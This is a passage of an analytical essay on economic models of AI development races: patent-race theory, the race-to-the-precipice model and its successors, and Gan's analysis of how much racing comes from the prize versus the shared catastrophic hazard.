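The same contrast appears with three parties. With a sensitivity of 0.1 in the difference form, they again choose 10 when each acts alone. But a party that breaks an agreement to hold to 4 gains about 19 instead of 26, and a party that cuts alone loses about 17 instead of 21.

### What patent races add

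Economists studied races to be first long before anyone applied them to AI. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models several firms that each pay for research in advance. The more a firm spends, the sooner it is likely to make the discovery, though the date remains a matter of luck. The first firm to make the discovery gets the whole reward. Suppose three laboratories have chances of roughly 10%, 20% and 30% a year of making the discovery. Their chances of being first are a sixth, a third and a half, in proportion to those rates, and the first discovery comes after 1.7 years on average.

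Luck thus turns a race with only one winner into something close to a Tullock contest. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) notes that the two are strategically equivalent if firms don't mind when the prize arrives. If they do mind, a firm's research spending has two effects. It brings the discovery forward, which makes it more valuable, and it shifts some of each rival's chance of winning to the firm, which creates no value. The firm gains from both. Loury concluded that, for a given number of firms, each spends more than is best for society even when the reward equals the discovery's full social value, and that too many firms may enter.

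More rivals do not necessarily make each firm try harder. Loury found that each firm spends less as the number of firms grows, because its chance of winning shrinks, though the first discovery still comes sooner. The three-party example follows the same pattern when the number of parties changes. The prize draws 2.2 units of extra activity from each of two parties and only 0.9 from each of ten, but the total rises from 4.4 to about 9. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, reversed Loury's result for the single firm by assuming that firms pay for research as they go, rather than up front, and stop paying when somebody wins. Each firm then spends more when it has more rivals. AI laboratories commit to data centres years ahead but pay researchers monthly, so neither model settles how another competitor would affect them.

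Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published another early model in 1980. According to *Distributional Competition* (2026), they stressed that an industry's structure affects the speed of research, the number of parallel laboratories and the risks they take. *Distributional Competition* lets firms choose the whole pattern of likely discovery dates, and finds that competing firms are at least as likely to have made the discovery by any given date as a planner would want. But in Sah and Stiglitz's model in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, total research does not depend on the number of firms and falls short of what society would want.

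*Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) shows that two competing firms may put in more or less effort than would maximise their combined value, depending on what the loser gets. When the winner gets 0.23 and the loser nothing, each firm puts in effort of 0.167, about twice the 0.085 that would be best for the pair. When the loser can copy the discovery at once and also gets 0.23, each puts in 0.073, although the best level would be 0.129. When the loser's reward is high enough, the firms free-ride, each hoping the other will pay for the discovery.

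In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of competition and innovation, Gilbert (2006) found a similar divide. More competitive markets generally give inventors stronger reasons to innovate when they can exclude others from using the invention and weaker reasons when they cannot, though he notes important exceptions.

In Doraszelski's calculation, overinvestment means investing more than would be best for the two firms. Customers and later inventors also benefit from discoveries, and he cites a 1977 study of 17 industrial innovations that put the median return to society at 56% and the return to the innovating firm at 25%. A race for a vaccine might therefore make up for firms' usual reluctance to invest. But in the three-party example, hurrying is harmful because each unit of activity beyond 4 does more harm than good.

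### Leaders and laggards

Real races last for years, and rivals can see who is ahead. A two-step race shows how this affects effort. Two firms compete for a prize of 100. Each step is a Tullock contest in which a unit of effort costs 1, and the winner moves one step closer to the finish.

If each firm needs one more step, the next contest decides the whole prize of 100. Each spends 25 and wins half the time, so being level is worth 25 to each after spending. Now suppose the leader needs one step and the follower two. The leader gets 100 if it wins the next contest and a level position worth 25 if it loses, so it has 75 at stake. The follower has only 25 at stake, because it gets nothing if it loses and only draws level if it wins. The leader therefore spends about 14 and the follower about 5, and the leader wins that contest three times in four. Both spend much less than they would if they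 were level.

Christopher Harris and John Vickers found this pattern in a more general model, which *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022) describes as a tug-of-war. Two firms pull a marker back and forth along a line, and a firm secures the patent when the marker reaches its own end. The outcome of each pull depends partly on luck. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader makes greater efforts than the follower, and effort rises as the gap between them closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985) reaches the same result for a two-stage race. Rasmusen also found that the firm in second place does not try harder. Kassab and Xie (2025) observed leaders making greater efforts than followers in a laboratory patent race, though not every experiment agrees.

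When luck matters less, laggards may give up altogether. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied a race for an indivisible prize and found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. In Hirshleifer's difference-form model, one side may make no effort even in a single contest. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, with a sensitivity of 0.04, the side that values it more makes an effort of about 66, while the other makes none and has a 7% chance of winning. A decisive contest can therefore create little pressure to hurry when one side is far enough ahead, and the pressure is greatest when rivals are close.

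### When one party slows, do the others?

An extra unit of activity changes a party's chance of winning most when that chance is a half, whichever formula applies. If one of the three parties cuts from 10 to 4, each of the other two sees its chance rise from 33% to 42%. Extra activity now has slightly more effect, so each increases to about 10.2. If there were only two parties, each would choose about 10.2 to begin with and have an even chance. If one then cut to 4, the other would become the clear favourite and reduce its activity to 9.9. In this type of contest, a party generally responds to a rival's restraint by speeding up if its own chance is below half and by slowing down if it is above half. These reactions are small compared with the cut itself.

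A shared hazard changes the rule, because if a catastrophe would wipe out every developer's winnings, a developer whose chances have just improved has more to lose by hurrying. In Gan's model, each laboratory has a business that is worth something apart from its chance of winning the prize. When the laboratories are level and one slows a little, the others also slow if the prize is large enough compared with that business, and speed up if it is smaller. With three laboratories, the prize must be worth more than three times one laboratory's business for the others to slow, and with four, more than eight times. With two laboratories, any prize is large enough.

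The loser's reward also affects how a firm responds when its rival slows down. In Doraszelski's race, a firm's gain from winning today is the prize minus the value of staying in the race. If the loser gets little, a slower rival makes staying in the race more valuable, so the firm gains less from winning today and slows down too. If the loser gets a lot because imitation is easy, a slower rival delays that benefit, so the firm speeds up to make the discovery itself. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm's response to a rival that stops developing depends on whether the rival's progress makes the firm's own further progress more valuable. If it does, the firm stops earlier when its rival does. If the two firms' technologies are independent, it carries on as planned.

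Restraint changes effort most when it makes a leader lose its lead. In the two-step race, the leader spends 14 and the follower 5, but if the leader pauses long enough for the follower to draw level, each spends 25. If both pause, the gap and their effort stay the same.

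## What does the race-to-the-precipice model show, and do later models agree?

In the contests described so far, every unit of activity did the same harm, whoever won. But a careless AI developer may do little harm unless its system is the first to work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built the race-to-the-precipice model on that idea in *Racing to the Precipice*, which *AI & Society* published in 2016. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still cites it for the claim that competition could encourage programmers to loosen restraints.

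### Safety as the price of speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which reflects its talent and money, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

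Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. If μ is 10, teams usually differ by several points, so a team seldom overtakes anyone by dropping all its precautions, which gains it one point. If μ is 0.1, the team with the fewest precautions nearly always wins.

In the model, a team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable e, called enmity, is the difference between winning and a rival winning safely, so it measures the size of the prize and need not involve hostility. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, while at e = 1 the winner takes everything and a losing team doesn't care whether the winner's AI is safe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that these payoffs assume a disaster hurts all firms equally, whoever causes it.

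In this model, the only drawback of taking precautions is that a team may lose the race. A team with no rivals would therefore choose complete safety, even if it cared nothing for the other people a disaster would hurt. By contrast, a country with no neighbours would still burn some coal because coal is cheap. The model leaves out the polluter's motive of saving money at others' expense, so any risk in it comes from competition between teams.

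In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this resembled AI research at the time, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it on average and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra win gains it es, and the cut gains it εes/μ in all. Against that, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

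s = μ/(en),

so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, the teams take complete precautions and there is no risk.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If both start with complete precautions and take turns adjusting, the first team's best reply is to cut its safety level to 0.82. The other's best reply to that is 0.70, and the replies continue through 0.62 and 0.57 towards 0.5, where neither gains by cutting further. Each team still has an even chance of winning, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

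### What the teams know about each other

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', stronger teams take more care. The formula is s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.45 and a team with 0.6 chooses 0.3. The weaker team cuts more because it will probably lose, and its precautions only matter if it wins. The stronger team then has to cut as well to stay ahead. When μ is no more than en − e + 1, the risk is

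1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

If every team can see every capability, only the gap between the top two matters. Say the leader has 0.9, the follower has 0.6, and e is 0.5. The leader can take precautions of 0.6, which is the gap of 0.3 divided by e. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.6, which is also 0.3, so the follower has no reason to try. If the leader took any more care, the follower would overtake it. The average gap between the top two teams is μ/(n + 1), and for μ up to e the risk is therefore

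1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

For larger μ, some leaders are so far ahead that they take complete precautions, and the formula has an extra term. The table gives the risk of disaster at e = 1.

| Teams | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
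| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

In every row, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from spreading true information. When μ is large, the race is most dangerous if capabilities are public, because a leader cuts its precautions whenever it sees a rival close behind, which happens often. When each team knows only its own capability, a winner is careless only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

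That also explains why extra teams can reduce the risk. With private capabilities and a large μ, the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At e = 1, the five-team race is safer than the two-team race once μ passes about 7. In the other two cases, more teams never make the race safer.

A smaller prize reduces the risk and can make public knowledge of capabilities safer than private knowledge. With two teams and μ = 1, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 eliminates the risk when nobody knows any capability, and reduces it to 56% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public. The paper's best-known finding, that information makes races more dangerous, therefore partly depends on a large prize.

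### Risk without a prize

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0, the private-information formula gives a risk of 33%. This is odd because neither team cares who wins, and the only drawback of precautions is a lower chance of winning.

The explanation lies in which equilibrium the formula describes. Balancing the gain and the cost of a small cut, as before, gives the condition

e(n − 1)s = c(1 − s′),

where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Many curves satisfy it. Armstrong and colleagues use the one on which a team with no capability takes no precautions, and safety rises in proportion to capability from there. At e = 0 the condition only requires safety to rise one for one with capability, from any starting point, until it reaches the maximum. If the weakest team starts at 0, every team chooses s = c and the risk is 33%. If the weakest team starts at 1, every team takes complete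 precautions and the risk is zero.

Complete precautions and the 33% solution are both equilibria, but the teams would prefer the first, which gives each of them a payoff of 1 instead of two thirds. Armstrong and colleagues also derive the formula by assuming that more capable teams score higher, but in the 33% solution s = c, so every team scores exactly zero. The formula's answer is therefore best ignored at e = 0.

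At e = 0.01 the formula gives a risk of 34%, and this time complete precautions are not an equilibrium. Suppose both teams plan to take complete precautions, and one of them has a capability of only 0.005. It will win only if its rival is even weaker, which happens one time in 200. Cutting its safety by 0.001 raises that chance by a fifth and makes a win only very slightly riskier, so it makes the cut. Slightly stronger teams then have to cut their own safety to stay ahead of it, and so do the teams above them. In equilibrium, a team of average capability takes only about half the possible precautions.

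A prize worth almost nothing thus creates a third of the possible risk. This can happen only because even the smallest lead guarantees a win, so the weakest team has no chance against a stronger one.

### When luck plays a part

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called two of the model's assumptions extreme: that the best performer always wins, and that only the winner's precautions affect the risk. The finished version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), relaxes both.

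Their model has two states, which choose safety and receive payoffs as Armstrong's teams do, but a lead only improves a state's odds of winning, through the difference-form contest described earlier. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives odds of about 1.8 to 1, and a lead of 0.5 gives about 20 to 1. As decisiveness increases without limit, the results for public knowledge approach Armstrong's.

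In this version the 34% risk from a tiny prize disappears. Suppose both states take complete precautions and one of them has a chance P of winning. If that state cuts its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by decisiveness × P(1 − P)ε. Winning rather than losing is worth e, the enmity, so the state gains e × decisiveness × P(1 − P)ε and loses Pε. Since 1 − P is less than 1, the loss is larger whenever decisiveness times enmity is 1 or less, so neither state cuts its safety. At a decisiveness of 6, this holds for any enmity up to about 0.17.

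Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when capabilities are unknown or private, the risk rises with decisiveness unless the risk is already zero. For public capabilities, they prove only that a perfectly decisive race is riskier than one decided mostly by luck. They say that states' beliefs about decisiveness can change during a project. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942, the American and British governments could forecast the work much more precisely, and the United States was spending heavily to speed it up.

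They also show when knowing rivals' capabilities reduces the danger. This knowledge makes states more careful if they discover they are far apart and less careful if they discover they are close. If a small lead nearly always wins, close rivals cut so many corners that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. As luck matters more, cutting corners helps a close rival less, so states that know each other's capabilities soon become more careful. States without that knowledge never learn that they are far apart, and they increase their precautions more slowly.

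In the paper's example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. At 6, Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49% for both, but this exact threshold means little outside the example. In the model, complete ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge at every level of decisiveness.

Emery-Xu and colleagues take their examples from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so better information might have slowed the race. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 was public, and the two countries were close in the satellite race. President Eisenhower had given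 the American satellite programme low priority, but he then hurried it, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months later. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, and the cases show more about how fast the two governments moved than about the precautions they gave up.

Free-riding enters the race if we drop the other assumption, that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Suppose the loser's system can too, and each state's precautions provide half of the overall safety. With e = 1, μ = 1, unknown capabilities and no luck, each state's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the risk rises from 50% to 75%. Half of a state's safety effort now protects its rival's success, which is worth nothing to the state making the effort. The 2022 draft compares safety of this kind to cutting carbon emissions. If several AI developers can each cause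 a catastrophe, the race to be first and free-riding both lower safety, and their effects add up.

### Learning while racing

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their precautions only once, although teams in a real race would have years to watch each other and change course. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, object that a model without time cannot show whether the threat of renewed racing would stop two rivals from breaking an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes time by letting two firms choose their speed at every date.

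*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a risky technology as they race. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level by chance in each period. It can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk. The payoffs are Armstrong's shifted down by 1, with 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster.

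Making the technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is a level ahead, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state uses it. If the powerful version's risk is below about 17%, both states always use it. Above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which both wait, and use the weaker version only if the laggard catches up. Calculated from their numbers, the risk over the whole race is about 4% when the powerful version carries a 21% risk. If engineers reduce that 21% to 16%, the risk over the whole race rises to about 17%, because both states now use the powerful version immediately.

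Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. They calculate it for the least dangerous equilibrium, and states that fail to coordinate might run larger risks at any level of safety. Past a certain point, further safety improvements reduce the overall risk again, and that point comes sooner when enmity is high. Armstrong's model has no similar effect, because in it anything that makes cutting corners less useful lowers the risk.

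The two models also differ on close races. When Armstrong's teams know each other's capabilities, a tie is the most dangerous case, because a team with no lead takes no precautions. Stafford and colleagues get a similar result when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, because the laggard doesn't gamble until it has caught up. But when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly effective, the laggard gambles while it is behind, and the risk falls if it draws level.

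In the patent races described earlier, firms that fell behind usually eased off, because they were paying for research whose cost they would probably never recover. A state that gambles with everybody's safety is harmed mainly if disaster strikes, and if it expects to lose and hates losing, it gives up little by gambling. In both Armstrong's and Stafford's models, greater enmity never lowers the risk.

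Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmity (e) above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory, and the two later models keep that limit. The simplest formula still works beyond it. With two teams and μ = 1, the risk rises from 50% at e = 1 to 75% at e = 2. Rivals with enmity above 1 would be the hardest to reassure, and governments are more likely than companies to feel this way.

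### When a careless developer pays for its own accidents

*To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) models developers who must complete a number of steps to reach supremacy in some area of AI. Safe developers spend resources on precautions at each step and move at normal speed. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and move faster, but risk a setback. In the basic version, that setback hurts only the unsafe developer, which is a change from the race-to-the-precipice model. Developers tend to copy strategies that have worked well for others rather than calculate an equilibrium.

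A simplified version with two developers illustrates the consequences. Each race is worth 100, and an unsafe developer can finish one and a half races in the time a safe one takes to finish one. Two developers of the same type share the winnings equally. Precautions have no direct cost, which keeps the arithmetic short. Each figure is a developer's average winnings over the time a safe developer takes to finish one race.

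| Chance that an unsafe developer loses everything | Each, if both are safe | Each, if both are unsafe | Unsafe developer facing a safe one | Safe developer facing an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 | 0 |
| 80% | 50 | 15 | 30 | 0 |

At 20%, both developers are better off if both hurry. At 50%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with 37.5 instead of 50. At 80%, it is a trust dilemma, because hurrying alone would earn a developer only 30. Enforcing precautions helps the developers most at 50%. Han and co-authors likewise conclude that unsafe development harms social welfare only under certain conditions, which depend partly on the time needed to win.

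The table leaves out harm to everyone else. A 20% chance of ruin might be a good bet for two companies but a terrible one for the public if the ruin spreads. Stafford and Trager criticise the model on this point because natural selection can eliminate careless developers only if their failures don't also ruin others. The basic model suits failures that mostly hurt the company responsible, such as a botched product launch, better than the shared hazard Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

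### More firms, and a promise to go slower

In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety reduces the chance of an existential catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

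In the 2026 paper's model, more firms make the race more dangerous, as they usually do in Armstrong's model. Each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed when it has more rivals, so splitting an industry into more firms raises the risk even if total spending stays the same. Armstrong's model cannot produce this result because its teams have no budget to divide. The 2026 paper's main results do not include Armstrong's exception for private capabilities.

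Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms keep racing. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

In an invented example, winning is worth 100 to a firm, and a catastrophe costs every firm 200, including any that stay out. The chance of catastrophe is 30% if one firm develops AGI and 40% if two race.

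| | Payoff of a firm that races | Payoff of a firm that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| One firm races | 10 | −60 |
| Both race | −50 | – |

A developer racing alone expects to gain 10. Its rival would lose 60 by staying out and 50 by joining, so it joins, and then both expect a loss. If neither raced, each would get 0, but either could then gain 10 by starting. A company that warns of catastrophe and keeps building could therefore believe its warnings, though a company that did not believe them might do the same.

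In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. When there are few firms, according to UChicago News, extra resources may let developers spend more on both safety and capability. Limiting computing power in such a market could therefore make AGI less safe when it arrives. These conclusions rest on assumptions about firms, and the paper has no data on how much real companies would cut back on safety when another competitor appears.

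In the model, if one firm can credibly commit on its own to spending more on safety, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The contest that Emery-Xu and colleagues use gives the same result in a simple case with two teams of equal and known capabilities, a decisiveness of 4 and an enmity of 1.

| | Neither commits | One commits to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of the team that commits | 0.5 | 0.8 |
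| Safety of its rival | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Payoff of the team that commits | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Payoff of its rival | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Risk of disaster | 50% | 28% |

The team that commits wins 37% of the time, down from 50%, but its wins are much safer. Its rival becomes the likely winner, so the rival gains less from extra speed and loses more from a disaster. The rival would gain even more than the team that commits, so each team might wait for the other to commit first.

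The result depends on luck partly deciding who wins. If even the smallest lead guaranteed a win, as in Armstrong's model, the rival could cut its safety to just below 0.8 and win every time. The risk would still fall, but the team that committed would get nothing.

The commitment also has to be binding. Once the rival has settled on 0.67, the first team would do better to cut its safety from 0.8 to about 0.59, and a rival that expects this has no reason to slow down as much. Bueno de Mesquita suggests in UChicago News that this pressure may explain why some AI companies ask for industry-wide rules, which would let them be careful without falling behind. Even a firm that cared only about its profits could want a common rule for that reason.

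## How much of the rush comes from the prize and how much from the shared risk?

Gan's model gives AI labs both a prize to race for and a shared risk, so removing either one shows how much of the danger depends on it. In the main scenario, the contest for the prize accounts for about two thirds of the danger that racing adds, averaged over two methods of calculation. If AI is less dangerous than that scenario assumes, the contest can account for less than half.

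### What a month of delay is worth

The model covers the period from when AI can do all of a company's software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every kind of thinking. Three labs divide their computing power, or compute, among paying customers, safety research and capability research, which produces stronger AI. Each lab gives 5% to safety and decides once how much to give to capability research. If all three choose 50%, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe, meaning loss of human control over AI, is 75%. The number of labs, the 18 months and the 75% come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50% is Gan's assumption.

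A lab that chooses a lower share delays all its later models. Safety researchers then learn more before each one arrives, but people also spend longer exposed to existing models. To compare these effects, Gan adds up the monthly chances of catastrophe into a cumulative hazard H. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H), so a probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.39.

When all the labs devote 50% to capability research, one more month of delay takes about 0.108 off this total through learning and adds about 0.026 through longer exposure. The net reduction is about 0.083 after rounding. It would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. Gan calls it the value of a month and quotes it as 8.3% a month. In symbols,

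V = H′(x)/τ(x),

where H′(x) is the hazard added by slightly raising the research share x, and τ(x) is the number of months saved by doing so. At 50%, an extra percentage point saves about three days and adds about 0.009 to the hazard.

### When a racing lab accepts delay

Suppose three labs each have a business worth 100 and compete for a prize of 300, the ratio Gan uses. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three businesses and the prize. The labs compete in a difference-form contest over arrival dates, in which each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5. If the labs are level, each has an expected prize of 100 on top of its business, so each has 200 at stake.

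Arriving a month earlier raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 5, or 2.5% of its stake. Getting the money a month sooner is worth another 0.25%, so a month of delay costs the lab 2.75% of its stake.

Delay also makes the lab's stake safer. But each lab produces only a third of the total hazard, so if it alone waits a month, the hazard falls by V/3. The lab will wait only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which requires V to be at least 8.25%. Gan calls this threshold the lab's hurdle.

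The same steps work for N labs with a monthly discount rate r. The contest's sensitivity κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, here 300 out of 600. A month's head start raises a lab's chance of winning by κ(N − 1)/N², which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N of its stake. Adding r and multiplying by N gives the hurdle

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, this is 0.75% + 7.5%. Of the 0.75%, 0.25% is ordinary impatience and 0.50% arises because each lab counts only its own third of the hazard.

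Under a common rule, the three labs choose one research share to maximize their combined payoff. The prize again gives the group no reason to hurry, and the labs take all of the hazard into account. The hurdle is then only 0.25%, so they accept many more months of delay.

### Removing one cause at a time

Gan removes the contest by giving each lab the same chance of the prize whenever it arrives. To remove the shared hazard as a cause of racing, Gan instead has each lab count all the danger its research creates, including the danger to the other two labs.

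| | Hurdle per month | Capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each lab counts a third of the danger | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

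(The 37 months is calculated from Gan's formula for arrival dates.) A share of 0.06% is small, but it is not a complete halt. In the model, compute doubles every six months, so after 69 months a lab has about 2,900 times as much as when it began, and 0.06% of that is more than its entire compute at the start.

A common rule removes 69 percentage points of risk. Removing the contest first removes 63 of those points, or 91%. If the labs already count all the danger they add, removing the contest removes only the 27 points that remain, or 39%. The average of the two shares is 65%.

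The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. Because of the contest and impatience, a lab loses 2.75% of its stake for each month of delay, and counting only a third of the danger triples the hurdle to 8.25%. Of the 7.5% that the formula attributes to the contest, 2.5% would remain if each lab counted all the danger it added. The other 5% exists only when both causes are present, so there is no better reason to assign it to one than to the other. Gan therefore reports both orders and their average.

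### The same test on the three-party example

The earlier example of three parties competing for a prize of 90 also allows this comparison. Removing the contest leaves each party's benefit and damage unchanged. Removing the shared harm as a cause means each party bears the full damage of 6 from each unit of its activity, instead of 2.

| | Activity in the three-party example | Research share in Gan's model |
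|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared harm | 10 | 50% |
| Contest only | 6.9 | 3.1% |
| Shared harm only | 8 | 0.33% |
| Neither | 4 | 0.06% |

In the example, removing the contest first closes a third of the gap between 10 and 4, and removing it second closes 48%, for an average of 41%. This average depends heavily on the size of the prize. If the prize rises from 90 to 360, the average becomes 66%, almost the same as Gan's.

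The two causes magnify each other in Gan's model but not in the example. In Gan's model, only the danger holds a lab back before its compute runs out, so a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger loses two thirds of its reason to slow down. A party in the example also slows down because each extra unit of activity brings it less benefit than the last.

### If AI is less dangerous

Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, based on a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety. A month of delay is then worth only 1.7%. The contest's share of the extra risk falls to 69% if the contest is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, averaging 44%.

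The prize matters less here because labs need less incentive to rush when rushing is less dangerous. In both versions, Gan adjusts the contest's sensitivity until the labs choose a 50% research share. At 75% risk, a year's head start must multiply a lab's odds by 2.5 to produce that share. At 25% risk, I calculate from Gan's formula that it must multiply them by only about 1.12.

If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the shared hazard are enough to make the labs choose more than 50%, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. Those estimates don't assume development at full speed, which should be more dangerous than average. But if the risk at full speed were that low, racing could be explained in this model without a prize.

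The rush also depends on the number of labs. In Gan's baseline, the hurdle is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, and the research share rises from 11% to 50% and then to the 95% maximum. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues got a similar result, but they divided a fixed pool of resources among the firms, while Gan gives every new lab its own compute. Gan's result depends on the total hazard staying the same as labs join. If each new lab brings its own hazard, the contest part of the hurdle peaks at three labs, and labs may slow down when a fourth joins. Total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

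### Why one careful lab achieves little

If one lab alone adopts the common rule's 0.06%, its rivals slow from 50% to 35% and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. A less drastic cut by one lab, to 5% or 10%, achieves 28 to 30% of what the same limit on all three would.

Most of the danger remains because the other two labs produce two thirds of it. Even if they didn't respond at all, the probability would fall to about 61%. They do slow somewhat, because each now has almost an even chance of the prize and therefore about 250 to lose instead of 200. (If one lab slows only slightly, its rivals don't respond at all in the baseline, because the prize is exactly three times one lab's business, the dividing line described earlier.)

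The table gives payoffs in the units used above, calculated from Gan's payoff formula.

| | Payoff of the lab that acts differently | Payoff of each other lab | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All race at 50% | – | 48 | 75% |
| One slows to 0.06% | 38 | 101 | 57% |
| All keep to 0.06% | – | 158 | 6% |
| One breaks the rule and races at 50% | 224 | 54 | 39% |

A lab that slows alone loses about 10, and its chance of the prize drops from a third to about 1%. Its rivals' payoffs double because they gain from its restraint, as free-riders do in a commons model, and also from the chance of the prize it gives up. The labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, so Gan expects a voluntary pledge on speed to fail. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, doesn't ask for one.

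In Gan's model, labs choose a research share only once, so they can't threaten to race again if another lab cheats. Firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can make that threat, which can sustain restraint that labs in Gan's model would abandon.

### If every lab published everything

If every lab instead published its capability findings immediately, all three would work from the same knowledge and arrive together, so no lab could improve its chance of the prize by hurrying.

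The shared hazard would also stop distorting the labs' choices. Each lab would contribute a third of a joint research effort, so its work would bring its own arrival forward only a third as much as before. Its share of the benefit would shrink to match its share of the danger, and its hurdle would fall to 0.25%, as under the common rule. Removing only the contest would leave the hurdle at 0.75%.

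Publication works here by making research a public good. That held research back too much in Doraszelski's race, but in Gan's model less research is safer. Research has no cost of its own in Gan's model. If it did, each lab would leave more of the work to the others, and the labs might go even more slowly than the common rule requires.

The AI Futures Project's proposals use the same incentive more narrowly. They would require each company to devote a minimum share of its compute, perhaps 25%, to safety research and to publish nearly all of that work. A company that tried to pass off capability research as safety research would pay for all of the work and share the results with its competitors. Auditors would mostly have to check that the work had been published, which is easier than deciding whether each project counted as safety research.

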